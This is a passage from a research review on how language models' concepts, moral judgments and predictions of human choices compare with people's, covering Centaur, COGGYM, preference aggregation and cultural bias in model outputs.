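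The conceptual structure a model appears to have can also depend on the task used to measure it. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared structures derived from feature lists, odd-one-out choices and direct similarity ratings. The human structures largely agreed across the tasks. The model's structure from feature lists accounted for 78 to 89% of the variation in the human ones, but its structure from similarity ratings accounted for only 14 to 51%. The paper tested early models, and Ningyu Xu's team later found a very stable structure in Llama 3. But they varied only the examples within one task, so their result doesn't show that newer models' structures would agree across tasks.

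### Comparisons with brain activity

Some researchers skip people's judgments and compare models with recordings of their brains. A common method takes a model's representation h of each object a person saw in a scanner, and fits weights w so that

predicted activity = w · h + b

matches the activity in one small region of the brain, where b is a constant. The researchers then test the prediction on objects they left out of the fitting, and repeat this across the brain. Using the representations that Llama 3 had formed from written descriptions, Ningyu Xu and colleagues predicted activity across much of the visual system in people looking at pictures. The prediction was better in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places than in those that handle basic visual detail.

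A good fit is easy to overrate because the fitted weights can draw on anything in the model that varies with brain activity, including very simple features. A model might predict the response to a picture of a wolf just because it distinguishes animals from tools. In recordings of speech, loudness and the sounds of words can produce a good fit even if meaning contributes nothing. Ningyu Xu's team therefore measured how much Llama 3 added to FastText and found that it explained considerably more. This shows that Llama 3's fit isn't due only to what FastText captures, but it doesn't rule out other simple explanations.

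Fitting weights also hides differences in emphasis. If a model contains information about colour but hardly uses it when judging similarity, fitting can give colour more weight. This may be why ChatGPT-3.5 looked better under this method in Du's study. It achieved 90% of the performance of the human-derived dimensions with fitted weights, but only about 60% when the researchers compared similarity matrices directly.

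Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, compared language models with the brain activity of both a speaker and listeners. They recorded the brain activity of a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, and then of 22 people listening to them. When people understand a story, some of their brain activity follows the speaker's. The researchers tested whether the meanings of the words could explain this, after accounting for how the words sounded. To measure meaning, they had 20 other people and five language models rate 766 words on ten dimensions, including space, time, causality and emotion.

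Both sets of ratings helped to explain the shared activity, and larger models came closer to people. Overall performance was similar, but the structure differed, most for emotion, animacy (whether something is alive) and "socialness" (relations between people).

This seems to conflict with the strong agreement about pleasant and unpleasant words that Qihui Xu and colleagues found. Both results may be correct, because the studies used different languages and rating scales, and Hong's team also examined what each dimension contributed to shared brain activity. A model could rank words well from sad to happy but represent less accurately how feelings relate to other things. The newest model in Hong's study was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the trend with model size suggests that later models may have smaller gaps. Still, these three dimensions matter more than most for values, because people care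 so much about living things, feelings and one another.

### Why structure matters for learning values

Rane and colleagues' warning about learners with different concepts also applies to learning from feedback, because a learner has to judge most new actions by their similarity to actions it already knows about. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, turned this idea into a mathematical argument. In their simplest case, a learner knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions and predicts the score of a new one as

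c_new (y₁ + y₂) / (σ² + c_old)

where c_new is the new action's similarity to each of the known ones, c_old is their similarity to each other, and σ² is an action's similarity to itself.

Suppose a household robot has learned that taking a child's sweets scores −1 and lying to a friend scores −2, on a scale where 0 is neutral. With σ² = 1, c_old = 0.5 and c_new = 0.6, it predicts a score of −1.2 for forging a signature. If the robot instead treats forgery as barely related to theft or lying, so that c_new is 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and will treat forgery as almost harmless. A mistake of the same size about c_old matters less. Setting c_old to 0 would give −1.8, an error of 0.6 rather than 1.0. The researchers showed that, in their model more generally, errors about how new cases resemble familiar ones do the most damage.

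The researchers first tested the theory in more than 2,300 simulations, in which an agent repeatedly chose among actions and received a score for each choice. They scrambled, to varying degrees, the agent's estimates of how similar the actions were. Agents with more accurate estimates earned higher scores and took fewer immoral actions. When the estimates were bad enough, agents did better by ignoring them.

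These simulations partly build in their conclusion, as an earlier version by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) shows. It defines the similarity of two actions as 6 minus the difference between their moral scores, so an agent that starts with the similarities already has most of the information about the scores it has to learn. For example, if saving a life scores 3, walking a neighbour's dog scores 1 and stealing a wallet scores −2, saving a life has a similarity of 4 to walking the dog and 1 to stealing the wallet.

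The experiments with human data are more convincing. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They asked people to judge how similar the actions were and to rate each one for morality, honesty, fairness and seven other qualities. They also collected similarities from a range of language models. A simple learning program then used one model's similarities to learn people's ratings of 25 actions, and had to choose well among the other 25 without further feedback.

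Programs whose similarity judgments were closer to people's generally made better choices. The correlation between this closeness and the quality of their choices was 0.63 for morality, 0.60 for loyalty, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. For morality, it rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only similarities between familiar and new actions, as the theory predicts. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which closer similarity judgments brought no significant benefit on new actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person.

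Models with human-like similarities might perform better for other reasons. To check this, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards people's and changed nothing else. Performance improved for every model, which is good evidence that the similarities themselves helped. But when the reward was the length of the description, similarities in length worked better than human similarities.

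It is less clear how much this matters for current language models. Training can change a network's representations, but the learning program's similarities were fixed. When nine chat models chose the actions themselves, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice while learning, and the correlation between human-like similarities and reward fell to 0.1. The models could already predict how people would rate such ordinary actions, which left little for the test to measure. All the human ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the 50 actions cover a very small part of what people value.

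### Tests on new and moral concepts

A fairer test would use newly invented concepts, so that models could not repeat opinions about them from their training data. For example, researchers could call a promise "orphaned" if the only person who would mind if it were broken has died. They could teach the concept to people and models with the same few examples, then ask which new cases count and which of three cases is the odd one out. If a model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, it would probably be extending the concept as they do. Repeating the test with feature lists and similarity ratings would show whether the structure holds across tasks.

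To compare moral concepts, researchers could change one fact in a story and see which judgments change. Suppose a nurse breaks a promise to sit with a patient. In a second version, she breaks it because someone else has had a heart attack. People will probably blame her much less in the second version but still think she owes the patient an explanation. A model that has only learned that emergencies excuse people might drop both the blame and the duty to explain.

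The researchers could then intervene inside the model, much as Gurnee and colleagues swapped one sport for another. Weakening the pattern for "promise" should make the model less likely to output that the nurse owes an explanation, without changing its estimate of how busy the ward was. If nothing changed, the pattern would probably not be the one the model uses to judge her.

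## How well language models predict human judgments and choices

Wynn and colleagues' chat models could already predict how people would rate everyday actions. Since 2023, researchers have tested such predictions on moral judgments, gambles, memory tests and the outcomes of experiments. The models do surprisingly well in familiar situations, but researchers disagree about how well they do in new ones.

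### Moral judgments

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how moral or immoral the behaviour was in 464 short scenarios that people had already rated (*Can AI language models replace human participants?*, 2023). The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the result helped make simulated participants (language models that answer as a person in a study would) a serious topic in psychology.

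Grizzard and colleagues replied in 2025 that a high correlation can hide a lot of disagreement. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and ignores whether they are equal. Here are five invented ratings on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good):

| Action | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a charity box | −4 | −2 |
| Reading a partner's messages | −2 | 0 |
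| Lying to get out of a dinner | −1 | 1 |
| Taking the last biscuit | 0 | 2 |
| Giving up a seat on the bus | 2 | 4 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the model is two points too high every time. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that people approve of lying to get out of a dinner, when they mildly disapprove. A measure that catches the error is Lin's concordance coefficient,

2 s_hm / ( s_h² + s_m² + (h̄ − m̄)² )

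where h̄ and m̄ are the average human and model ratings, s_h² and s_m² are their variances, and s_hm is their covariance. In the example the averages are −1 and 1 and the other three quantities are all 4, so the coefficient is 8/12, or about 0.67.

Whether this error matters depends on how the ratings are used. Adding two points to every rating doesn't change how the actions rank, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know which actions people would forbid.

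A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the cases are very different from one another. Suppose the model's ratings equal people's average ratings plus random errors. If s is the standard deviation of people's ratings and e is that of the errors, the correlation is

s / √( s² + e² )

With e = 0.5, a set of scenarios ranging from murder to rescuing a child might have s = 2, which gives 0.97. A set of white lies might have s = 0.5, which gives 0.71. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the lower figure is more informative because people don't need a model to compare a murder with a rescue.

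*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with American participants on harder, realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When a moral rule conflicted with the best overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. For example, a model might answer no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" The biases probably come from post-training, based on the researchers' comparison of models with and without it.

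*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, argues that even perfect agreement with people's verdicts would not be enough to make a model morally competent, because the model must also base its verdicts on the considerations that matter morally. A model that condemns an act only because the story contains the word "stole" will agree with people when the story describes a theft, but not when it describes a man who stole a kiss from his wife.

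### One model for 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model intended to predict human choices in general. The researchers rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text and compiled them into a dataset, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, participants choose between an 80% chance of 4 points and a guaranteed 3 points. In others, they play slot machines with unknown payouts, memorise letters, or predict the weather from tarot cards. The text before each choice describes what the participant has been told and has done so far.

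The team built Centaur by adding new parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and leaving the original ones unchanged. They trained the new parameters to predict the next token, but counted errors only on tokens that recorded a person's response, not on the experimenters' instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored each model by its average −log p, as in pre-training, on the choices those participants made. The table converts these scores into typical probabilities, so higher is better. Psychologists developed the specialised models for particular tasks.

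| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a new number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | None |

The rows are not comparable, because guessing is right 50% of the time when there are two options and 33% when there are three. On the familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case. This is impressive because each specialised model had to handle only one kind of task.

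The new story was about magic carpets, while the one in the training data was about spaceships. In the third test people chose among three options, and Psych-101 contained similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The logic problems were further from the training data, because the team had excluded all studies of logical reasoning. Centaur also predicted people's behavior well in six other types of experiment missing from its training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

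The team then had Centaur generate all the choices in some experiments, feeding each choice back into the text. In a game with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and it tried unfamiliar machines about as often as they did. In another task, some simulated participants planned ahead, some only repeated what had worked, and others mixed the two, much as real participants do.

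Centaur's predictive ability also seems to be specific to people. In four economic games, it predicted human players with 64% accuracy, but artificial players designed to have matching statistics with only 35%. People also tended to take longer over choices Centaur was more uncertain about, although it was not trained to predict response times for most of these tasks.

### Did Centaur learn the tasks or a shortcut?

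A model can predict people's choices well without using the information they based those choices on. For instance, if most participants press the same key several times in a row, the record of past presses may be enough to predict the next one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, and in another they replaced them with an order to output J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

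Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in both conditions. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It did better with the true instructions, so it was using some of the information in them, but Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand the instructions.

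The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Without the instructions, the text still described every event, for example that a participant refused to plant a certain tree, got no points and would have got 50 by accepting. A person could work out the task from a few pages of that. The order to press J is an odder test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant does, and the record showed the participant pressing other keys. A sensible human forecaster would also ignore the order. The result with only past choices is harder to explain away, though it covers only two tasks.

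Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the question on a larger scale. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = ( ln k − cost after removal ) / ( ln k − cost with full text )

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the log loss from guessing uniformly at random. With two options, ln k is 0.69, so if the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.48, R is 0.21/0.25, or about 0.84.

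That is also roughly what happened when they removed the instructions. R fell only to 0.84 on average. They then replaced the details of what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", and cut the instructions down to a list of permitted keys. R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the past choices left, it was −0.26. These models were therefore using the content of the experiments and could not predict choices well from past choices alone.

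Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed predictions in an odd-one-out task, where each trial is independent. It did change them, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the participant's last answer. These results are good evidence against the simplest shortcut. But the models tested were smaller ones related to Centaur, and vague phrases make the text unlike anything in training, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar wording rather than the lost information.

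### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Predicting a person's next choice is much easier than generating a whole series of human-like choices, because each prediction starts from the person's real choices so far and earlier errors don't carry over. Suppose a participant switches slot machines once in 100 trials. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch.

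Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that Centaur has a version of this weakness. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, and the title compares it with the reliable simulator of human participants that psychologists would like to have. The researchers ran Centaur on three tasks. In one, the better of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but adapted less well to the swap when it played, and in some runs it never changed machines at all. (The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning program and not from people, which makes this the least convincing of the three tests.)

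The second task was the two-slot-machine game in which Binz's team had reported that Centaur played like people. Participants are told which machine to choose for the first four trials, then choose freely either once or six times. People explore more when they have six free choices, because they will have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's play did not show this difference, and that its choices did not improve over the free trials as people's did.

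The two teams' results conflict only in part. Binz and colleagues compared the number of points earned and the overall amount of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how play changed with the number of trials left. A simulated player can earn as many points as people do and explore as much on average, yet explore at different times. Psychologists designed the task to study that timing, so Namazova and colleagues' result matters more to anyone hoping to replace human participants.

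The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. The test was not in Centaur's training data. A specialised model beat Centaur at predicting and imitating people, and Centaur made far more errors than people.

Imperfect simulated participants may still be useful if the results are checked against human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten held-out human experiments, and report that theories built on simulated data can generalise to people. This is less demanding than replacing people altogether, because human data can still show when a theory fits only Centaur.

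### Does prediction explain anything?

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this tells us much about the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of memory must rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict data with that pattern as readily as real data. If its predictions had failed, nobody would know whether to blame the training data, the network's design or one of its 70 billion parameters, so the failure would not have refuted any idea about people.

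Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models background documents about the structure of one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on the task. Some predicted people's behavior about as well as Centaur did. If quite different systems can fit human behavior equally well, a good fit can't show that any of them works as people do.

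*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the paper on Centaur, describes a study in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The team prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the original study's explanations, but much less well than Centaur did.

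The team then found that in every choice Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, people had taken the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the new formula fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7 on a measure of misfit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the strict rule. The team used Centaur to find what the strict rule missed, but the explanation comes from the formula.

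The same team has since developed this way of building models further, according to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026). This work replies indirectly to the charge that prediction teaches us nothing. Oh and Gobet defend much the same use of such models. They treat them as estimates of how much of people's behaviour in an experiment can be predicted at all, which shows how much predictable behaviour a theory still misses. Neither reply answers Namazova's objection about simulated behaviour.

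The dispute over explanation matters most for situations that differ from those in the data. Otherwise, someone who only wants predictions may not care about explanation. A railway timetable, for example, predicts trains well without explaining why they run. During a strike the timetable is no use, but someone who understands the railway can still say which trains are likely to leave.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

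Policymakers and researchers often want to know how people would respond to a change, such as a new message about vaccines. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. For each experiment, it compared the message's effect on the average simulated answer with the real effect. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so the model wasn't just recalling results.

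These forecasts are among the best evidence that language models can predict something new about people. But the studies were of a familiar kind, with a familiar population, and a correlation does not show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) used language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced roughly three quarters of the main effects, but only around half of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The effects they produced were usually larger than the human ones, and when the original study had found no effect, the models usually produced one. A charity that used such a model to choose between two appeals might pick the better one but greatly overestimate how much it would raise, or spend a lot to switch between appeals that work equally well.

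### People as more rational than they are

The lotteries in Psych-101 show another common error. Lottery N is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average and lottery U is worth 3, so someone trying to maximize their average points would choose N. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people a version of this choice in the 1970s, 80% took the sure amount.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are*, compared several leading models of the time with a large collection of such choices. Whether simulating people or predicting their choices, the models favored the option with the higher average value more than people did. When asked to infer what someone wanted from what that person chose, the models agreed closely with human participants, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally.

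This result complicates the idea of a proxy for the human world model, because a person's world model includes beliefs about how other people behave, and some of those beliefs are wrong. The language models seem to have learned these beliefs better than the behaviour itself, as sceptics would expect from training on what people say. A machine could rely on such a model to predict how someone will interpret a neighbour's choice, but it should be more careful when using the model to predict the choice itself.

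Post-training appears to make the problem worse. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), a later paper from the Centaur team, uses Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. It reports that post-training makes models match human behaviour less closely, whatever their family, size or training objective. It also notes that the human-like biases of early models have tended to give way to more rational behaviour. Newer pre-trained models still predict people better than older ones, but post-training now worsens their predictions more than it used to. The models most people use have all been post-trained, so they are usually not the versions that best predict human behaviour.

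Prompts can correct some of this. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, asked models to play a court weighing evidence from old London trials, and gave them equations for how to change their minds. One was

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

where strength of evidence means how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. With α = β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for rational belief. If the old odds of guilt are 1 to 4 and the evidence is 8 times likelier under guilt, the new odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. A person who gives too little weight to the old odds might have α = 0.5. The odds then become 4 to 1, or 80%.

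Large models could approximately follow such rules when the prompt contained them, and smaller ones could learn to do so with further training. Language models can therefore simulate many kinds of imperfect reasoner, but researchers still need human data to determine which kind a particular person is.

### Broad tests

Any single study can happen to suit the models or not, so researchers have begun to combine many. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), brought together 20 datasets to test whether models can predict how the answers of a group of people divide among the options. On its scale 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common, and 100 is a perfect prediction. The best model at the time scored about 41. Post-training helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt on questions where they were divided. (How well models represent particular groups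 and individuals is a subject of its own.)

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, assembled a larger collection of 258 experiments from 100 papers. Most concern common sense about the physical and social world, including how much blame someone deserves and what a speaker means. The researchers ran 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, through the same instructions and questions that people had answered. They scored each model by R², the square of the correlation between its average answers and people's, and compared this with how well one half of the human participants predicted the other:

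| Type of experiment | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

An R² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, well below the 0.95 that Dillion's team reported for a much weaker model. The most likely reason is that these experiments make small, deliberate changes to a situation, so the cases are more alike than the Dillion team's 464 scenarios, which varied widely in how immoral they were. Like correlation, R² would not fall if a model rated everyone as too blameworthy by the same amount, so the researchers also compared the full distribution of answers. On text, the distance between the best model's answers and people's was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human sample.

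Wu and colleagues found that poor data is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is also not simply a result of the models outperforming people. In the 11 experiments that had correct answers, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini tended to resemble people more where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Gemini could name the paper behind an experiment in 29 of 175 cases, but it did not predict the experiments it recognised significantly better than the others.

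Larger models did better. Among the open models, release date made little difference once the researchers accounted for size, and progress was much slower than in mathematics or programming. The researchers suggest that progress was slower because developers can't automatically check and reward a judgment about blame. Models have continued to improve since April 2026, so the gap may already be smaller.

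The results also varied widely around the average. Gemini matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others on the same topic, sometimes within a single paper. A model's average score on moral questions is therefore weak evidence that it will predict people's judgments in a particular case. Someone who wants to rely on its moral predictions would need evidence from cases very like their own.

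### Familiar cases and new ones

Much of the success so far has been interpolation, which means predicting a new case that lies among known ones. Centaur predicted choices among three options after learning from similar tasks with two options and with more than three. GPT-4 forecast the results of new survey experiments, but thousands of similar experiments already existed.

Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly affected how well their models predicted new participants in the Psych-101 experiments. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion, if they trained enough additional parameters. The gap between the best and worst of their eight main models was 0.03 on the −log p scale. On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the gap grew to 0.24, and the larger models were clearly better.

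They also compared all 14 trained models with the strongest ordinary model in the study, which had 14 billion parameters and no training on human choices. All 14 beat it on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones, partly because most of the 14 were smaller. Still, most of what they had learned from ten million human choices did not carry over well enough to make up for their size. Oh and Gobet consider such models trustworthy for the types of experiment they were trained on, but unvalidated for other types.

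A decisive test would need experiments that nobody has yet run. Researchers could design a hundred that differ from existing work by increasing degrees. Some would change only the participants, while others would use a new story, a new combination of familiar elements, or a situation with no close precedent. For moral judgment, the last group might include a debt that passes to whoever moves into the debtor's house. The researchers would seal the models' predictions before collecting any human answers, then score them by their distance from those answers as well as by correlation.

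The models would also need to be compared with three simple baselines. One could copy the result of the most similar published experiment, another could assume that people choose rationally, and the third could be a panel of ordinary people guessing what others would say. The most informative experiments would be those where all three baselines are wrong. If a language model still predicted people's responses closely in those experiments, and its errors grew only slowly as experiments became less similar to published ones, it would have learned something general about how people judge and choose. If it did no better than copying the most similar experiment, its accuracy would depend on having seen similar cases. A human participant and a language model should also complete some of the experiments from beginning to end, because Namazova and colleagues found failures in full runs that predictions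 of single choices had missed.

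## Whose judgments a language model represents

Most of these tests compared models with people's average answers. But a machine that serves the woodland owner has to use her idea of a healthy wood, which may differ from the average person's. The people who wrote the training text disagreed about many things, so a model's answer could reflect one group's view, a blend of many groups' views, or a view that nobody holds.

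### A mixture of writers

An idealised pre-trained model would give every piece of text the probability

P(text) = Σ_a P(a) P(text | a)

Here a is a writer or a type of writer, P(a) is a's share of the training text, and P(text | a) is how likely a is to write this text. Statisticians call such a sum a mixture. Training text rarely comes with a description of its author, but a model that infers what kind of person is writing will predict the next word better.

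A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each writer becomes

P(a | prompt) = P(a) P(prompt | a) / P(prompt)

Suppose foresters wrote 1% of all texts about woods, and walkers, poets and estate agents wrote the rest. Foresters mention "basal area" (the total cross-section of the tree trunks on a hectare) in 20% of their texts, and everyone else in 0.02%. If a prompt contains the phrase, the probability that a forester wrote it rises from 1% to about 91%, and the model should continue roughly as a forester would.

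Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy dataset to test whether a network can learn to model different authors. He generated 10,000 documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A small network learned to predict the documents without information about who wrote them. Andreas could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. When he set the network's starting activity to the average for A-type documents, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

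Andreas argues that the network as a whole has no beliefs about its world, because the documents it was trained on contradict one another. He thinks beliefs exist only for the author it is imitating at the time. He found signs of this in GPT-3. When the prompt described Pat, a physicist watching a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first.

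Critics often complain that language models average everyone's opinions. Optimists can reply, based on the mixture account, that the model can be conditioned on a particular person. If the prompt contains enough about the woodland owner, most of the weight should move to writers like her. This works only if the training text includes people sufficiently like her and the prompt picks them out.

Such a model would need what Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, called algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the relationships it contains between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances match those in real groups of people. A model that gets overall support for a policy right but attributes that support to the wrong people lacks this fidelity. The researchers gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions based on real survey respondents, and its simulated votes in American presidential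 elections agreed closely with the votes those respondents had reported. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples".

### Why an average can be nobody's view

Without conditioning, averaging can produce an opinion that no one holds. Suppose three villagers are discussing an old oak:

| | The oak is dying | If it is dying, we should fell it | We should fell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
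| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each villager's views are consistent. Ben votes to keep the oak because he thinks a dying oak should stand, and Cora votes to keep it because she thinks it is healthy. But a majority thinks the oak is dying, a majority thinks a dying oak should be removed, and a majority votes to keep it.

A model that answers the three questions in separate conversations, giving the most common answer each time, will reproduce the majority's contradiction. If it answers all three in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the prompt. A "yes" to the first question removes Cora from the mixture, a "yes" to the second removes Ben, and the third answer should then be Ana's. So an ideal mixture gives consistent answers within a conversation but not necessarily between conversations. A planning system that consults a model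 thousands of times, with a fresh prompt each time, may therefore get answers that contradict each other.

Post-training averages people in another way. Developers collect comparisons from many raters and train a single reward model on all of them, usually without telling it which rater made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between random pairs, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule that some committees use for voting:

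BC(a) = average over alternatives b of P(a is preferred to b)

For example, imagine five raters comparing advice for a woman whose father can no longer live alone. Three of them rank moving him in with her first, hiring a carer second and a care home last. The other two put the carer first, the care home second and moving in last. The table shows how often each piece of advice wins:

| Advice | Against moving in | Against a carer | Against a care home | Average |
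|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move him in | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hire a carer | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Care home | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model will score the carer highest, although three out of five raters prefer moving him in to the carer. That may be a sensible compromise, since the carer is everyone's first or second choice. But if the developers had left out the care home, moving in would have won by 60% to 40%. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

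Raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who favour moving in pretend to consider the carer the worst option, the averages become 60% for moving in, 50% for the care home and 40% for the carer, so moving in wins.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including this information leaves each of the richer 80% worse off by 1 unit and each of the others better off by 20. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, so the chatbot is trained to omit it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from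 comparisons alone.

Their partial remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide where hidden context makes the ratings conflict. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method detects disagreement between people, but it doesn't determine whose judgment should prevail.

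### Whose views appear by default

If a prompt doesn't specify whose opinion is wanted, the answer depends on the starting weights P(a), and some people write far more of the internet than others. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had undergone little or no post-training, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. The model described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Its summaries changed United Nations documents less, perhaps because diplomats had already negotiated the wording. A handful of examples can't measure the size of the bias, but they do show that it existed before developers did much post-training.

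*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls to nine early models and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' views on climate change differ from Republicans'. The models represented some groups especially poorly, such as people over 65 and widowed people. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only slightly closer to that group's.

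*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used the World Values Survey, a long-running study of moral and social attitudes, to compare GPT models with people in 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. According to IT Brief UK, the researchers later repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and the results hardly changed.

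In June 2026, *The Economist* put questions from the same survey to 25 leading models and placed the models on a standard map of cultures, where one axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reported that every model but one fell in the self-expression half of the map. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash went further toward self-expression than Sweden, the most extreme country. According to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, popular GPT models were also more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

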